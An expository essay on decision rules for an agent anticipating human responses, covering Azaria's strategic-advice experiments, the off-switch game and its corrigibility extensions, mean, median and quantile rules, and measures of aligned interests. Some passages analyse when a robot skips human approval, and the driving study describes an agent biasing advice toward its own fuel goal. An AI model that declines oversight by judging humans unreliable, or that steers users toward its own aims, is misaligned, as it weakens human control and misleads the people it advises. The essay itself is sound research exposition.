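In *Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions*, Azaria, Gal and colleagues tested models of how people respond when the same person deals with the same agent repeatedly. In their first experiment, an agent that knew the traffic conditions recommended one of four roads to work each day, and a driver then chose which to take. The driver's goal was a short trip, while the agent's was to save fuel. Participants knew that the agent's goal differed from theirs, and they played about 25 rounds on average.

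In the model that best fitted earlier participants, drivers chose somewhat randomly, and their memories of past trips faded quickly at first and then more slowly. The agent used this model to simulate 10,000 drivers for each possible balance between fuel and the driver's time. It chose a weight of 58% for fuel and recommended roads accordingly.

| Recommended road | Fuel (liters) | Travel time (minutes) | Advice followed |
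|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 64.0 | – |
| Best for the driver | 6.44 | 56.6 | 63.6% |
| Best for the agent | 5.88 | 64.3 | 31.0% |
| Balanced using the human model | **5.08** | 64.8 | 52.6% |

An agent that recommended only what suited itself soon lost its influence over drivers. The agent with the human model saved more fuel by sometimes giving advice that was slightly worse for itself, because drivers who benefited from its advice were more likely to follow it again. It used less fuel with real drivers than the 5.52 liters it had used in simulation, so they treated it better than the model predicted. This is the opposite of the overestimation bias Azaria warns about.

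The second experiment, on a car's climate control, compares this approach with assuming a rational human. Azaria and colleagues reason that if both sides were fully rational, the agent would always recommend the lowest power level. When it did so with real people, they followed the advice 19.5% of the time and chose an average power level of 4.44. With advice based on the learned model, the average fell 11%, to 3.95.

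A third agent planned much more thoroughly, working out the best advice for every situation that could arise. This required a simpler human model, and the agent reached only 4.36. The researchers suggest that it relied too heavily on a noisy model, while the better agent used its model only as a guide. An agent following the mean rule runs the same risk, because the harder it optimizes against a human model, the more the model's errors affect its choice. Later experiments with Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, test the same problem in teams.

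Even an agent that can predict a crowd's responses perfectly must choose whether to plan on the mean or the median. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) reports 119,147 choices from games that instructors ran with their classes. When players could give away any part of 100 points, the mean gift was 25.7 and the median 25. When they had to propose a split that the other player could reject, the mean offer was 44.1 and the median 49, because some very low offers pulled down the mean. To take an example not from the paper, suppose an agent can exchange 46 points for such an offer and will accept whatever it gets. An agent planning on the median would make the exchange, since it would come out ahead more often than not, but one planning on the mean would decline, since it would lose about 2 points on average.

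### Letting the human decide

An agent can also use its model of the human to decide whether to ask before acting. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure whether a planned action would be good for the human. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

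Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4 (own example). Acting at once has a mean payoff of 2. If the human knows which case it is and always decides correctly, waiting yields 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, for a mean of 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

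Waiting is valuable because the human's decision depends on whether the action is good. If the robot knew only that humans approve 60% of actions, and treated approval as random, it would expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from waiting and would choose to act. The rational human in the example also approves 60% of the time, but waiting for that human is worth 6. The robot couldn't distinguish this human from one who approves at random just by counting past approvals.

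Real humans make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) considers a human who makes the best choice with probability p and the opposite choice otherwise. In the example, waiting is then worth 6p − 4(1 − p), or 10p − 4.

| Probability that the human decides correctly | Wait | Act | Switch off | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | **6** | 2 | 0 | Wait |
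| 0.9 | **5** | 2 | 0 | Wait |
| 0.7 | **3** | 2 | 0 | Wait |
| 0.6 | **2** | **2** | 0 | Wait or act |
| 0.5 | 1 | **2** | 0 | Act |
| 0.4 | 0 | **2** | 0 | Act |

The robot stops deferring when p falls below 0.6, the probability it assigns to the action being good. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the decision should go to the robot or the human, whichever is more likely to be right.

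The kind of mistake matters too, and Wängberg and colleagues allow different error rates for good and bad actions. As an example not taken from their paper, suppose a bad action has a value of -30 instead of -10. One human approves every good action and half of the bad ones. Another approves two thirds of the good actions and stops all the bad ones. Both are right 80% of the time, but waiting is worth 0 with the first human and 4 with the second.

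Wängberg and colleagues also show that a human who errs in this way is equivalent to a rational human who, with probability 1 − p, has exactly the opposite utility. The game is then a mixture of a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game. An agent following the mean rule can average over both, so it doesn't have to decide which one it is in.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the noisy formula instead, so the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Their noise parameter is β = 1/η, and a larger β means more noise. At β = 5, the human decides correctly about 88% of the time if the action is worth 10 or −10, but only 55% of the time if it is worth 1 or −1 (own calculation). A robot that is 60% confident should therefore let the human decide in the first case and act on its own in the second. It would ask about important decisions and handle trivial ones alone, which is roughly what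 most people would want from an assistant.

A robot that is almost certain of an action's value has little reason to ask a human first. Suppose its belief about that value is a normal distribution with a mean of 2. Waiting for a rational human then gains about 3.07 over acting when the standard deviation is 10, but only 0.17 when it is 2 (own calculation). A small amount of human error is enough to cancel the smaller gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

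Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence, though one that is always very uncertain, and so always defers, might seem safer. Adding more uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. On their account, an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. This favors an accurate human model over a deliberately pessimistic one, provided that the robot has the human's utility as its goal. The result doesn't carry over to an agent with goals of its own, such as the one that aimed to save fuel.

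*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the game to several agents. In one version, an agent defends a computer network against an adversary and can ask a human who has seen the adversary's move. With probability p the human is rational and aligned with the defender, and otherwise the human recommends the worse move. If p is 1, the defender has a reason to ask whenever it has relevant uncertainty about the payoffs. If p is one half, asking is at best as good as acting alone, and below that the defender never prefers to ask.

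The original game shows why one half is the limit (own derivation). Let G be the expected gain from the cases where the action is good, and L the expected loss from the cases where it is bad, with their probabilities included. In the example, G is 6 and L is 4. Acting is worth G − L, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth pG − (1 − p)L. Waiting therefore beats acting by pL − (1 − p)G, and beats switching off by pG − (1 − p)L. Adding these two margins gives:

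(2p − 1)(G + L)

If p is below one half, the sum is negative, so at least one of the margins must be negative. Waiting is then worse than acting or worse than switching off, whatever the sizes of G and L. The same calculation applies to the defender's two moves.

The limit doesn't apply to every game with several agents. When two agents both serve the human but are unsure whether their own interests conflict, Dable-Heath and colleagues find cases where an agent becomes more willing to ask as the human becomes less rational, which they call counterintuitive. This happens because each agent also responds to what the other is likely to do, so a change in the human's reliability affects both agents.

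### The median and very unlikely payoffs

The median rule is attractive because an agent that follows it chooses the action with the highest payoff that it has at least an even chance of reaching. An agent that maximizes the mean may choose an action that loses almost every time, if a rare success is large enough to make up for the losses.

The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks the agent for 5 and promises 10 billion in return, and the agent thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the promise is true. The mean payoff from paying is 10 − 5 = 5, so an agent using the mean rule pays. The median payoff is −5, so an agent using the median rule refuses. If the agent refused under the mean rule because it thought the promise less likely, the stranger could promise more. Armstrong presents resistance to such offers as a main advantage of the median. Another is that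 the median is finite even when a distribution has no finite mean. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2 if the first head comes on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds 1 to the mean, so the mean is infinite, while the median is 2.

A defender of the mean rule can reply, as a commenter called Irgy did, that larger promises are less believable, so the stranger gains nothing by promising more if credibility falls at least as fast as the promise grows. Another commenter, Houshalter, objected that common ways of assigning probabilities give more probability to anything with a short description, and some enormous numbers are very short to write down. Irgy answered that a number can be easy to name but hard to deliver, which seems right for promises made by people.

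The second reply is that utility has an upper bound. If no outcome can be worth more than 1,000, a one in a billion chance adds at most a millionth to the mean, and the agent keeps its 5. Irgy used a bound of this kind against the St. Petersburg game. The economist Peter Fishburn proved that Savage's conditions already imply bounded utility, so assuming a bound isn't arbitrary. But a bound low enough to make the unlikely promises unattractive also limits how much the agent cares about very large benefits that are real.

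### Judging many choices together

Armstrong accepts that the median breaks independence, but he argues that this matters little if the agent makes one choice for its whole future, working out the median total payoff of every policy it could follow and picking the policy with the highest. Violating independence harms an agent when it faces a sequence of decisions and can be led to reverse itself, as with the other job above, but an agent that commits to one policy doesn't face such a sequence.

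Choosing this way also brings the median closer to the mean, relative to the size of the total. The two never differ by more than one standard deviation, if the distribution has one. Over many similar and independent choices, the mean total grows in proportion to their number, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root. Mennen saw a tension here, because if the rules agree under realistic conditions, the muggings can't be a realistic reason to prefer the median. Armstrong replied with an example of many small bets to show when the rules agree. Suppose a bet costs 0.3 and pays 1 with probability 0.4 (my numbers, not Armstrong's). The median net payoff from one bet is −0.3, so the median rule rejects it. The median from two such bets is +0.4, because at least one of them wins 64% of the time. The rules still differ on offers with extreme payoffs that come up too rarely to average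 out, and Armstrong wants the agent to refuse those offers.

In the running example, the agent needs to consider only three jobs together for the median rule to make the same choice as the mean rule, provided the operator's responses are independent. The median total is then 9 for Guarded, 15 for Routine and 22 for Open, and no mixture of the actions has a higher median total than Open (own calculation).

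But a human's responses often aren't independent. Suppose the operator has a fixed attitude and will oppose all three jobs, ignore them all or help with them all, with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The median total for Open is then only 12, and the agent stays with Routine however many jobs it adds. Repetition averages out an operator's slips and moods, but not the agent's uncertainty about what kind of person the operator is. So an agent that is mainly unsure about the human's interests can't count on the two rules agreeing in the long run.

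Armstrong's own test case is wearing a seat belt. Suppose each car trip without one carries the same tiny chance of death, and the lifetime risk is below 50%. An agent that considered only seat belts would never wear one, because its median outcome is to survive without the trouble of buckling up. Armstrong calls this ridiculous, but points out that people face many other small risks, such as crossing the road without looking, and that ignoring them all would bring the total above 50%. The agent therefore takes most precautions, but stops once its chance of death is just under 50%. Adding injuries to the possible outcomes makes it more careful, since they are more common than deaths. Even so, its caution about death is a poor basis for safety because it depends on which other risks the agent happens to face.

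### From the median to the worst case

The median rule is the case τ = 1/2 of Manski's quantile preferences, in which τ can be any fraction between 0 and 1. In 2010 Marzena Rostek showed which conditions on preferences lead to such a rule. As in Savage's result, the agent's choices reveal a probability distribution, but here they also reveal τ, and the utilities only have to rank the outcomes.

A lower τ makes the agent more cautious, and as τ approaches 0 the agent considers only the worst payoff with positive probability. In the running example, changing τ alone can produce all three choices (own calculation).

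| τ | Guarded | Routine | Open | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | **3** | 0 | −10 | Guarded |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.7 | 3 | **5** | 4 | Routine |
| Above 0.7 | 3 | 5 | **14** | Open |

An agent can therefore move between the worst-case rule and the median rule by changing a single number. A low quantile also takes account of several unlikely kinds of opposition together, whereas a probability threshold can exclude all ten kinds if each has only a 1% chance. With τ = 0.05, the agent adds up their probabilities and still chooses Guarded. But the choice in the example changes abruptly at 0.1, so an agent that isn't sure whether the chance of opposition is 9% or 11% may not know which choice to make.

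### Where the mean and the median fail

The mean rule's main weakness is that a rare response can decide the choice when nobody knows how rare it is. Suppose that under Open the operator might also do something that causes the agent a loss of 10,000 (own example). Open's mean stays above Routine's only if the chance of this is below about 1.1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident of that, the agent would need about 27,000 recorded jobs under Open without a single case. Few agents will have such a record with one operator, so the choice depends on a guess. A guess of 1 in 10,000 favors Open and a guess of 2 in 10,000 favors Routine, while Open's median is 4 in both cases.

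But the median doesn't reflect the size of a disaster, even when the disaster is likely. If an action yields 6 with probability 0.51 and −1,000 with probability 0.49, its mean is about −487, but its median is 6, so an agent using the median rule would choose it over Routine's 5. Another commenter, Lumifer, made the same point with a policy whose median outcome is one pony, though it might also bring two ponies or the conversion of the universe into paperclips.

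A mistaken estimate can also matter a lot under the median rule. If the probabilities in the last example were 0.49 and 0.51, the median would drop from 6 to −1,000, while the mean would fall by only about 20. The median is insensitive to errors about rare responses but sensitive to errors about responses whose total probability is close to one half. The rule is therefore especially hard to use when planning for a human who helps about half the time and opposes the other half.

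Houshalter proposed a compromise. The agent imagines averaging n random draws from each action's distribution of results, then ranks actions by the median of that average. With n = 1 this is the median rule, and as n grows it approaches the mean rule. At n = 2 the 49% disaster counts, because 74% of the time at least one of the two draws is a disaster. At n = 100 the agent still ignores most risks below about 0.7%, including the loss of 10,000 (own calculation).

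Lumifer objected that nothing determines the right n, and Houshalter conceded that there was no objective way to set it. But if an agent expects to run a known number of independent jobs, that number is a natural choice for n. The agent then ranks actions by their median total over those jobs, as in the three-job calculation above.

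## The case for letting shared or opposed interests set the assumption

The mean and median rules both need probabilities for the human's responses. So far these have come from counting past responses or from general models of behavior. A third view is that the agent can infer much of what to expect from what the human wants. People will look for the response that hurts the agent most if they want it to fail, or helps it most if they want it to succeed. How close they get to that response depends on how well they can pursue their aims.

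In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described two companies that sell the same good, one of which chooses its output first. Salas (2025) works through the model in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*. In this example, which uses my own numbers, the profit on each unit is 12 minus the two companies' total output. The second company could hurt the leader most by producing so much that every unit sells at a loss. A leader that planned for this would produce nothing and earn 0. But the second company would lose money too. If the leader produces q, the second company earns the most by producing (12 − q)/2. A leader that knows this produces 6 and earns 18, while the second company produces 3 and earns 9. If they chose at the same time, each would produce 4 and earn 16.

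The worst-case rule is far too pessimistic even though the two companies are competitors. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) finds that players' interests partly overlap in the overwhelming majority of two-player games, even simple ones, although machine learning research has concentrated on zero-sum games.

### How far a correlation moves the expected payoff

A simple model quantifies this view (own derivation). Suppose the human has K possible responses after the agent acts. Each has a utility for the agent and a utility for the human, drawn from a joint normal distribution. The agent's utilities have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and their correlation with the human's is r. The human picks the response with the highest utility for themselves.

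The agent's utility from any response then has two parts. One moves with the human's utility, rising by r standard deviations for every standard deviation by which the human's rises. The other has nothing to do with the human's utility. Because the human chooses only by their own utility, the unrelated part averages out to zero in the response they pick. That response lies, on average, m standard deviations above the human's mean, where m is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. So the agent's expected payoff is:

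μ + r × m × σ

The statisticians H. A. David and Janos Galambos established the general result behind this formula, and *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates it for use in searching large databases. With five responses, m is 1.163. An action with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 then has these expected payoffs:

| Correlation r | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
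|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 2.67 | 3.84 | 5.00 | 6.16 | 7.33 |

At r = −1, the human's favorite response is always the agent's worst, and the worst of five responses gives the agent 2.67 on average. At r = +1, the human's favorite is always the agent's best. At r = 0, the human's choice is no better or worse for the agent than a random one, so the mean is the correct assumption.

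In this model, an agent should assume the mean response from someone whose interests are unrelated to its own, and something close to the best case from someone whose utilities are highly correlated with its own. Azaria instead suggests assuming a median or mean response when past interaction shows a high correlation. In this model, assuming the mean in that case is too cautious.

The correlation r also changes which action is best, because a wide spread of payoffs helps the agent when the human choosing among them shares its interests and hurts it when their interests are opposed. Suppose one action has a mean payoff of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. With five responses, the second action is better if r is above 0.43.

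An agent should care more about alignment when the human has more ways to respond, because m grows with the number of responses. It is 0.56 with two, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. Against a fully opposed human with a hundred responses, the action in the table would have an expected payoff of about 0 instead of 2.67.

The result doesn't depend much on the normal distribution. *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2022) studies games in which the second player's payoff in each outcome equals the first player's with probability p and is otherwise an independent draw from the same uniform distribution. If the second player sees the first player's action and picks their own best response, the first player's expected payoff is p times the expected best case plus 1 − p times the mean (own calculation). The paper finds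 that when the players instead take turns switching to their best response, for any p above zero they settle at a pure Nash equilibrium with high probability if the game is large enough.

The less rational the human is, the less the agent's expected payoff shifts from the mean, whether their interests are shared or opposed. Suppose the human misjudges each response by a random error and picks the one that looks best. Let q be the correlation between how good responses look to the human and how good they are for the human. The expected payoff becomes μ + r × q × m × σ (own derivation). An operator whose utility has a correlation of 0.8 with the agent's, but whose judgment has a q of 0.5, gives the agent the same expected payoff as one with perfect judgment and a correlation of 0.4. If q is 0, the mean is the right assumption whatever the human wants.

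### Ortega and Legg's friends and foes

In *Modeling Friends and Foes*, the DeepMind researchers Ortega and Legg (2018) describe attitudes without giving the other side its own utility function. They start with gambling machines called two-armed bandits. In each round, the machine hides a reward behind one of two arms, and the agent gets the reward if it picks that arm. The agent plays 1,000 rounds, either tossing a coin each time to choose an arm or pulling one arm 500 times and then the other 500 times. Both strategies use each arm about equally, so a machine that did not respond to the agent's strategy would give the same reward for both.

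Some of the machines react to the strategy. The next table gives the expected reward per round, calculated here from Ortega and Legg's formula below. The attitude parameter is β.

| Machine | β | Coin toss | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Tossing a coin protects the agent from a hostile machine, as it does in matching pennies, but it also gives up the help of a friendly machine, which must predict the agent's choice to put the reward in the right place. An agent that treated every machine as hostile would earn 0.50 from the friendly one instead of 0.72.

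The formula comes from an objective that the two sides share or fight over. Let X be the agent's action and Z the response. Each side starts with habits, Q(X) and Q(Z), and ends with a strategy, P(X) and P(Z), that takes the other side into account. The objective is:

J = E[U(X, Z)] − (1/α) KL(P(X) ‖ Q(X)) − (1/β) KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

The first term is the agent's expected payoff. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The second and third terms therefore penalize departures from habit. The agent always tries to maximize J, and α determines how freely it can change its strategy.

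The sign of β determines whether the responder is a friend, who also maximizes J, or a foe, who minimizes it. The size of β determines how far the responder will depart from habit to do so. When β is near zero, the penalty for even a small departure is so large that the responder hardly reacts. As the size of β grows, the penalty disappears and the responder can choose almost any response.

For a given strategy of the agent, the responder's best choice is:

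P(z) = Q(z) × e^(βU(z)) / N

Here U(z) is the agent's expected payoff if the response is z, and N makes the probabilities add up to 1. The responder multiplies each response's habitual probability by a factor that depends on how good that response is for the agent. The machines in the table habitually put the reward behind the first arm 40% of the time. If the agent always pulls that arm, the friendly machine multiplies 0.4 by e, which gives 1.09, and leaves the other 0.6 unchanged. The probability of a reward rises to 1.09/1.69, or 64%. With the adversarial machine, it falls to 20%.

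This is the formula for a noisily rational human, with the agent's utility in place of the human's. If a noisily rational human has many possible responses and the utilities are jointly normal, then β is roughly η × r × (σ_H/σ), where η is the human's reliability and σ_H is the standard deviation of the human's utility (own derivation). The attitude parameter β therefore depends on alignment, competence and how much the human has at stake. A value near zero can mean that the human's interests are unrelated to the agent's, that the human chooses almost at random, or that the human cares little about the outcome.

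Ortega and Legg then tested how the best strategy changes with β. They used a machine with four arms whose average rewards rose from −0.2 to 0.2 while their standard deviations fell from 2 to 1. When β was near zero, a highly rational agent pulled the arm with the highest average. When the machine was hostile, the agent had to randomize its choices. When the machine was friendly, the agent settled on one arm, but as β rose this became an arm with a lower average and a larger spread. A friendly machine can improve a widely spread reward with a smaller departure from its original distribution. Weighting a normal distribution of rewards by e^(βU) shifts its mean by β times the variance and leaves its spread unchanged (own derivation), so the attitude parameter determines how much spread adds to or subtracts from an arm's value, just as the correlation does.

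In the last experiment, the agent chose a rule for sorting 25 points into two classes, and the environment chose the correct labels. A strongly hostile environment defeated a fixed rule by flipping the labels. An agent that could react did much better by slightly randomizing its rule.

#### The attitude parameter in the running example

Suppose the operator's habits are the running example's probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the operator sees the agent's action before responding, and the agent can pick any of the three actions without penalty. If the operator responds optimally, an action's score J is (1/β) × ln(sum of Q(z) × e^(βU(z))). This score is close to the action's worst payoff when β is very negative, approaches its mean payoff as β approaches zero, and is close to its best payoff when β is very positive. Open scores highest when β is above about −0.046, Routine when β is between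 about −0.68 and −0.046, and Guarded when β is below about −0.68 (own calculation).

The score used for these thresholds includes a penalty for the operator leaving their habits. When β is negative, this penalty raises the score, even though the agent doesn't receive it as payoff. If the agent cares only about its own payoff, it should use the mean payoff under the changed probabilities. It then switches from Open to Routine at about −0.023 and from Routine to Guarded at about −0.36. The table compares the two calculations. Guarded has a value of 3 in every case.

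| β | Routine: score | Routine: mean payoff | Open: score | Open: mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.24 | 0.29 | −7.70 | −10.00 |
| −0.4 | 3.76 | 2.75 | −4.30 | −9.69 |
| −0.1 | 4.37 | 4.23 | 2.90 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 5.60 | 5.60 |
| +0.1 | 4.60 | 4.68 | 7.65 | 9.42 |

At β = −0.4, an agent that used the score would choose Routine and earn 2.75 on average, less than the 3 it could have had from Guarded.

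By either calculation, slight hostility is enough to make Open a mistake. At β = −0.023, the probability of opposition under Open rises only from 10% to 14%, but help also becomes less likely. The thresholds are small partly because of the units of utility. If the agent doubled all its utilities, half the β would describe the same behavior. An attitude parameter estimated in one task therefore doesn't carry over to another with different stakes. A correlation has no units, so doubling the utilities wouldn't change it.

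### Measuring how far interests align

The most obvious measure of alignment is the correlation between the players' payoffs. In *Game Harmony*, Zizzo (2000) proposed using either the Pearson correlation or the Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the payoffs. Two standard games illustrate the Pearson version.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The correlation between the players' payoffs across the four outcomes is −0.69 (own calculation). In a stag hunt, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt the stag. A hunter who hunts a hare gets 3, whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. The correlation between these payoffs is exactly 0.

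*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) explains that any two-player game is the sum of a zero-sum game and a game with identical payoffs. If both players' utilities have the same variance, and r is the correlation between them, the identical-payoff game accounts for (1 + r)/2 of that variance and the zero-sum game for the rest (own derivation). By this measure, the Prisoner's Dilemma is about 15% common interest and the stag hunt is half.

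Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who wanted a way to place any game between full conflict and full alignment, objected to the correlation for three reasons. It is the same in both directions, although one side may treat the other better than it is treated in return. It does not account for how rational the players are. It also gives every outcome equal weight, including outcomes that no sensible player would choose.

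A game in which each side picks a number from 0 to 10 illustrates the first objection. The agent's payoff is the sum of the two numbers, and the human's is their own number minus the agent's. Each side does best by picking 10, but the human's choice is also best for the agent, while the agent's is worst for the human. The correlation between their payoffs is 0, so we can't infer either effect from it.

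The last objection can be even more serious. The following game is based on one of Turner's, but with more extreme payoffs in one cell. The agent chooses the row, then the human chooses the column. Each cell gives the agent's payoff, then the human's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Bottom | −10, 10 | 1, 1 |

The agent does better with Top whatever the human chooses, and the human then prefers Right, so both get 2. Yet the correlation is −0.98 because of one cell that the agent will never allow. In Turner's version, that cell has payoffs of −0.5 and 0.5, and the correlation is +0.93 (own calculations).

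Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, defend counting every outcome when measuring alignment. They study machines that act for human clients and want to separate alignment (how similar two parties' preferences are) from capability (how well each party satisfies its own). Which outcomes occur depends on capability, so a measure of alignment that ignored outcomes the players avoid would change whenever the players became more skilled, even if their preferences stayed the same. Their measure compares the two utility functions after putting them on a common scale. With the scaling used in their experiments, it equals 1 − √((1 − r)/2), so it contains the same information as the correlation r (own derivation). It is about 0.08 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.29 for the stag hunt.

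Their reply makes sense for describing a relationship. An agent choosing an action needs something narrower, which is how the human will respond to that action. It can get this by calculating the correlation separately for each of its actions, across the human's possible responses (own suggestion). In the number game, this correlation is +1 for the agent and −1 when calculated from the human's side, so it is no longer symmetric. In the last table it is +1 for Top, and the harmful cell no longer affects it. Turner's second objection remains, because the correlation still doesn't measure how well the human chooses. With only two responses, it is also crude, because it can only be +1, −1 or undefined.

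#### Kosoy's coefficient

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, answered Turner with a measure of what the human actually does. It takes the agent's strategy as fixed and compares the agent's expected payoff with the lowest and highest payoffs the human could have given it:

a = (actual − worst) / (best − worst)

The coefficient is 0 if the human does the most harm they can and 1 if they help as much as they can. It is different in each direction, and frequent mistakes lower it even if the human means well. Sourbut and colleagues define a player's capability by a fraction of the same form, but use the player's own payoff.

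The table compares the measures, assuming a rational human who sees the agent's action first (own calculations).

| Game and agent's action | Correlation, all outcomes | Correlation, after the action | Kosoy's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, either action | −0.69 | −1 | 0 |
| Stag hunt, stag | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| The game above, Top | −0.98 | +1 | 1 |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, the agent should assume the worst case, even though the players have some interests in common. In the stag hunt, a rational human who sees the agent go after the stag will join in, even though a correlation of 0 between their interests would suggest assuming the mean.

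One critic objected that the coefficient describes results, whereas alignment is about incentives. A human who helps by accident gets the same coefficient as one who helps on purpose. Even in a zero-sum game, a human who acts against their own interests could have a coefficient of 1. Kosoy's definition can include incentives if we assume, as in the table, that the human does what is best for themselves, but then it depends on that assumption being right.

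Close alignment can still lead to a bad result when both sides choose at once. Sourbut and colleagues prove that there are games in which the alignment between the players approaches its maximum, yet the only equilibrium is almost as bad as possible. The traveler's dilemma, a well-known game, comes close to this. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, whoever named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. The payoff correlation is about 0.99 (own calculation), because both players mostly want high numbers. But each gains by naming a number just below the other's, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. If the agent can name 100 first, a rational human replies with 99, and the agent gets 97 instead of 2.

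### Weighting the best case against the worst

If the human is neither a friend nor an enemy, the agent needs something between the best and worst cases. Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for this in 1951. The agent picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and gives each action the value:

w × best payoff + (1 − w) × worst payoff

At w = 0 this is the worst-case rule. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts that Hurwicz had in mind situations with so little evidence that the decision-maker can't assign probabilities. He was less interested in the weighted average than in the broader question of why a rule should depend only on the best and worst payoffs. Arrow and Hurwicz (2011) address the same question in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, an appendix written decades before it went online.

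Ignorance itself leads the agent to disregard the middle payoff. Suppose the agent has no reason to think any of the operator's responses more likely than another, so swapping payoffs between responses doesn't change how it values an option. Suppose also that its valuation doesn't depend on how finely it divides the responses. Now compare an option that pays −10 if the operator opposes and 14 otherwise with one that pays 14 if the operator opposes and −10 otherwise. Neither option distinguishes ignoring from helping, so the agent can treat those two responses as one. The options then differ only by a swap of payoffs, so the agent must be indifferent between them. Swapping payoffs again turns the second option into (−10, −10, 14), so the agent must also be indifferent between that and the first option, (−10, 14, 14). Open pays (−10, 4, 14), which is at least as good as (−10, −10, 14) and no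 better than (−10, 14, 14), so the agent must value all three equally even though their middle payoffs differ.

Few people would accept that conclusion for a human operator. The agent should surely prefer a payoff of 14 to one of 4 when the operator ignores the job, if nothing else changes. The 2020 essay points out that adding this requirement to the others produces a contradiction. The problem comes from assuming complete ignorance. An agent that knows operators usually ignore its jobs has good reason to care about the middle payoff.

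In the running example, Hurwicz's rule selects Guarded when w is below about 0.54 and Open when it is higher (own calculation). It never selects Routine, whose main advantage is yielding 5 nine times in ten. Even weights give Open a value of 2, far below its mean of 5.6.

Hurwicz's rule doesn't specify how much weight w to put on the best case, but in the normal model above, the right weight follows from the correlation r. The best case is on average m × σ above the mean and the worst case is the same distance below it, so the rule gives μ + r × m × σ when w = (1 + r)/2 (own derivation). This weight is also the share of common interest in the game. The two cases get equal weight if interests are uncorrelated, and the best case gets a weight of 0.75 if the correlation is 0.5. If the human makes mistakes, r × q replaces r.

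Kosoy's coefficient suggests a way to get the weight without knowing the human's utility. Rearranging its definition gives:

actual payoff = a × best payoff + (1 − a) × worst payoff

This is Hurwicz's rule with a as the weight. An agent that has measured the coefficient in its past dealings with someone can therefore use it as an estimate of w for the next decision (own observation). The weight then reflects what the agent has observed rather than its temperament.

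The estimate works if the human's response falls, on average, at about the same point between the agent's worst and best outcomes whatever the agent chooses. Even the running example doesn't quite meet this condition. The coefficient is 4.5/5 = 0.90 under Routine and 15.6/24 = 0.65 under Open, although the operator opposes, ignores and helps with the same probabilities in both. The coefficients differ because ignoring the job counts as the best case under Routine but as only a little better than halfway under Open. An agent that took its weight of 0.90 from Routine alone would value Open at 11.6, about twice its true mean.

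The estimate fails completely if the human's behavior changes with the agent's action. The waiting operator described earlier, who behaves well until given full control, could have a high coefficient under Routine and a coefficient of 0 under Open. And an agent that has always chosen Guarded can't calculate the coefficient, because the best and worst payoffs are both 3 and it would have to divide zero by zero.

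#### When the human is indifferent

In bilevel optimization, the mathematical study of leaders and followers, a leader who knows exactly what the follower wants must still decide how optimistic to be. The follower always picks one of their own best responses, but there may be several. An optimistic leader assumes the follower will pick the one that is best for the leader, and a pessimistic leader assumes they will pick the one that is worst for the leader. The pessimistic assumption is still much milder than the worst-case rule, because it excludes every response that is less than best for the follower.

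Salas gives an example in which the leader chooses a number x and wants |x| + y to be as small as possible. The follower then chooses y between 0 and 1 and wants xy to be as large as possible. If x is positive, the follower picks 1, and if x is negative, the follower picks 0. At x = 0, the follower doesn't care. An optimistic leader chooses 0 and expects a total of 0. A pessimistic leader expects a total of 1 there, so they choose a number slightly below 0, which gives the follower a reason to pick 0 and keeps the total close to 0. So a leader who knows what the follower wants can often avoid choosing between optimism and pessimism by offering a small incentive, which may be easier than finding out whether the follower is friendly.

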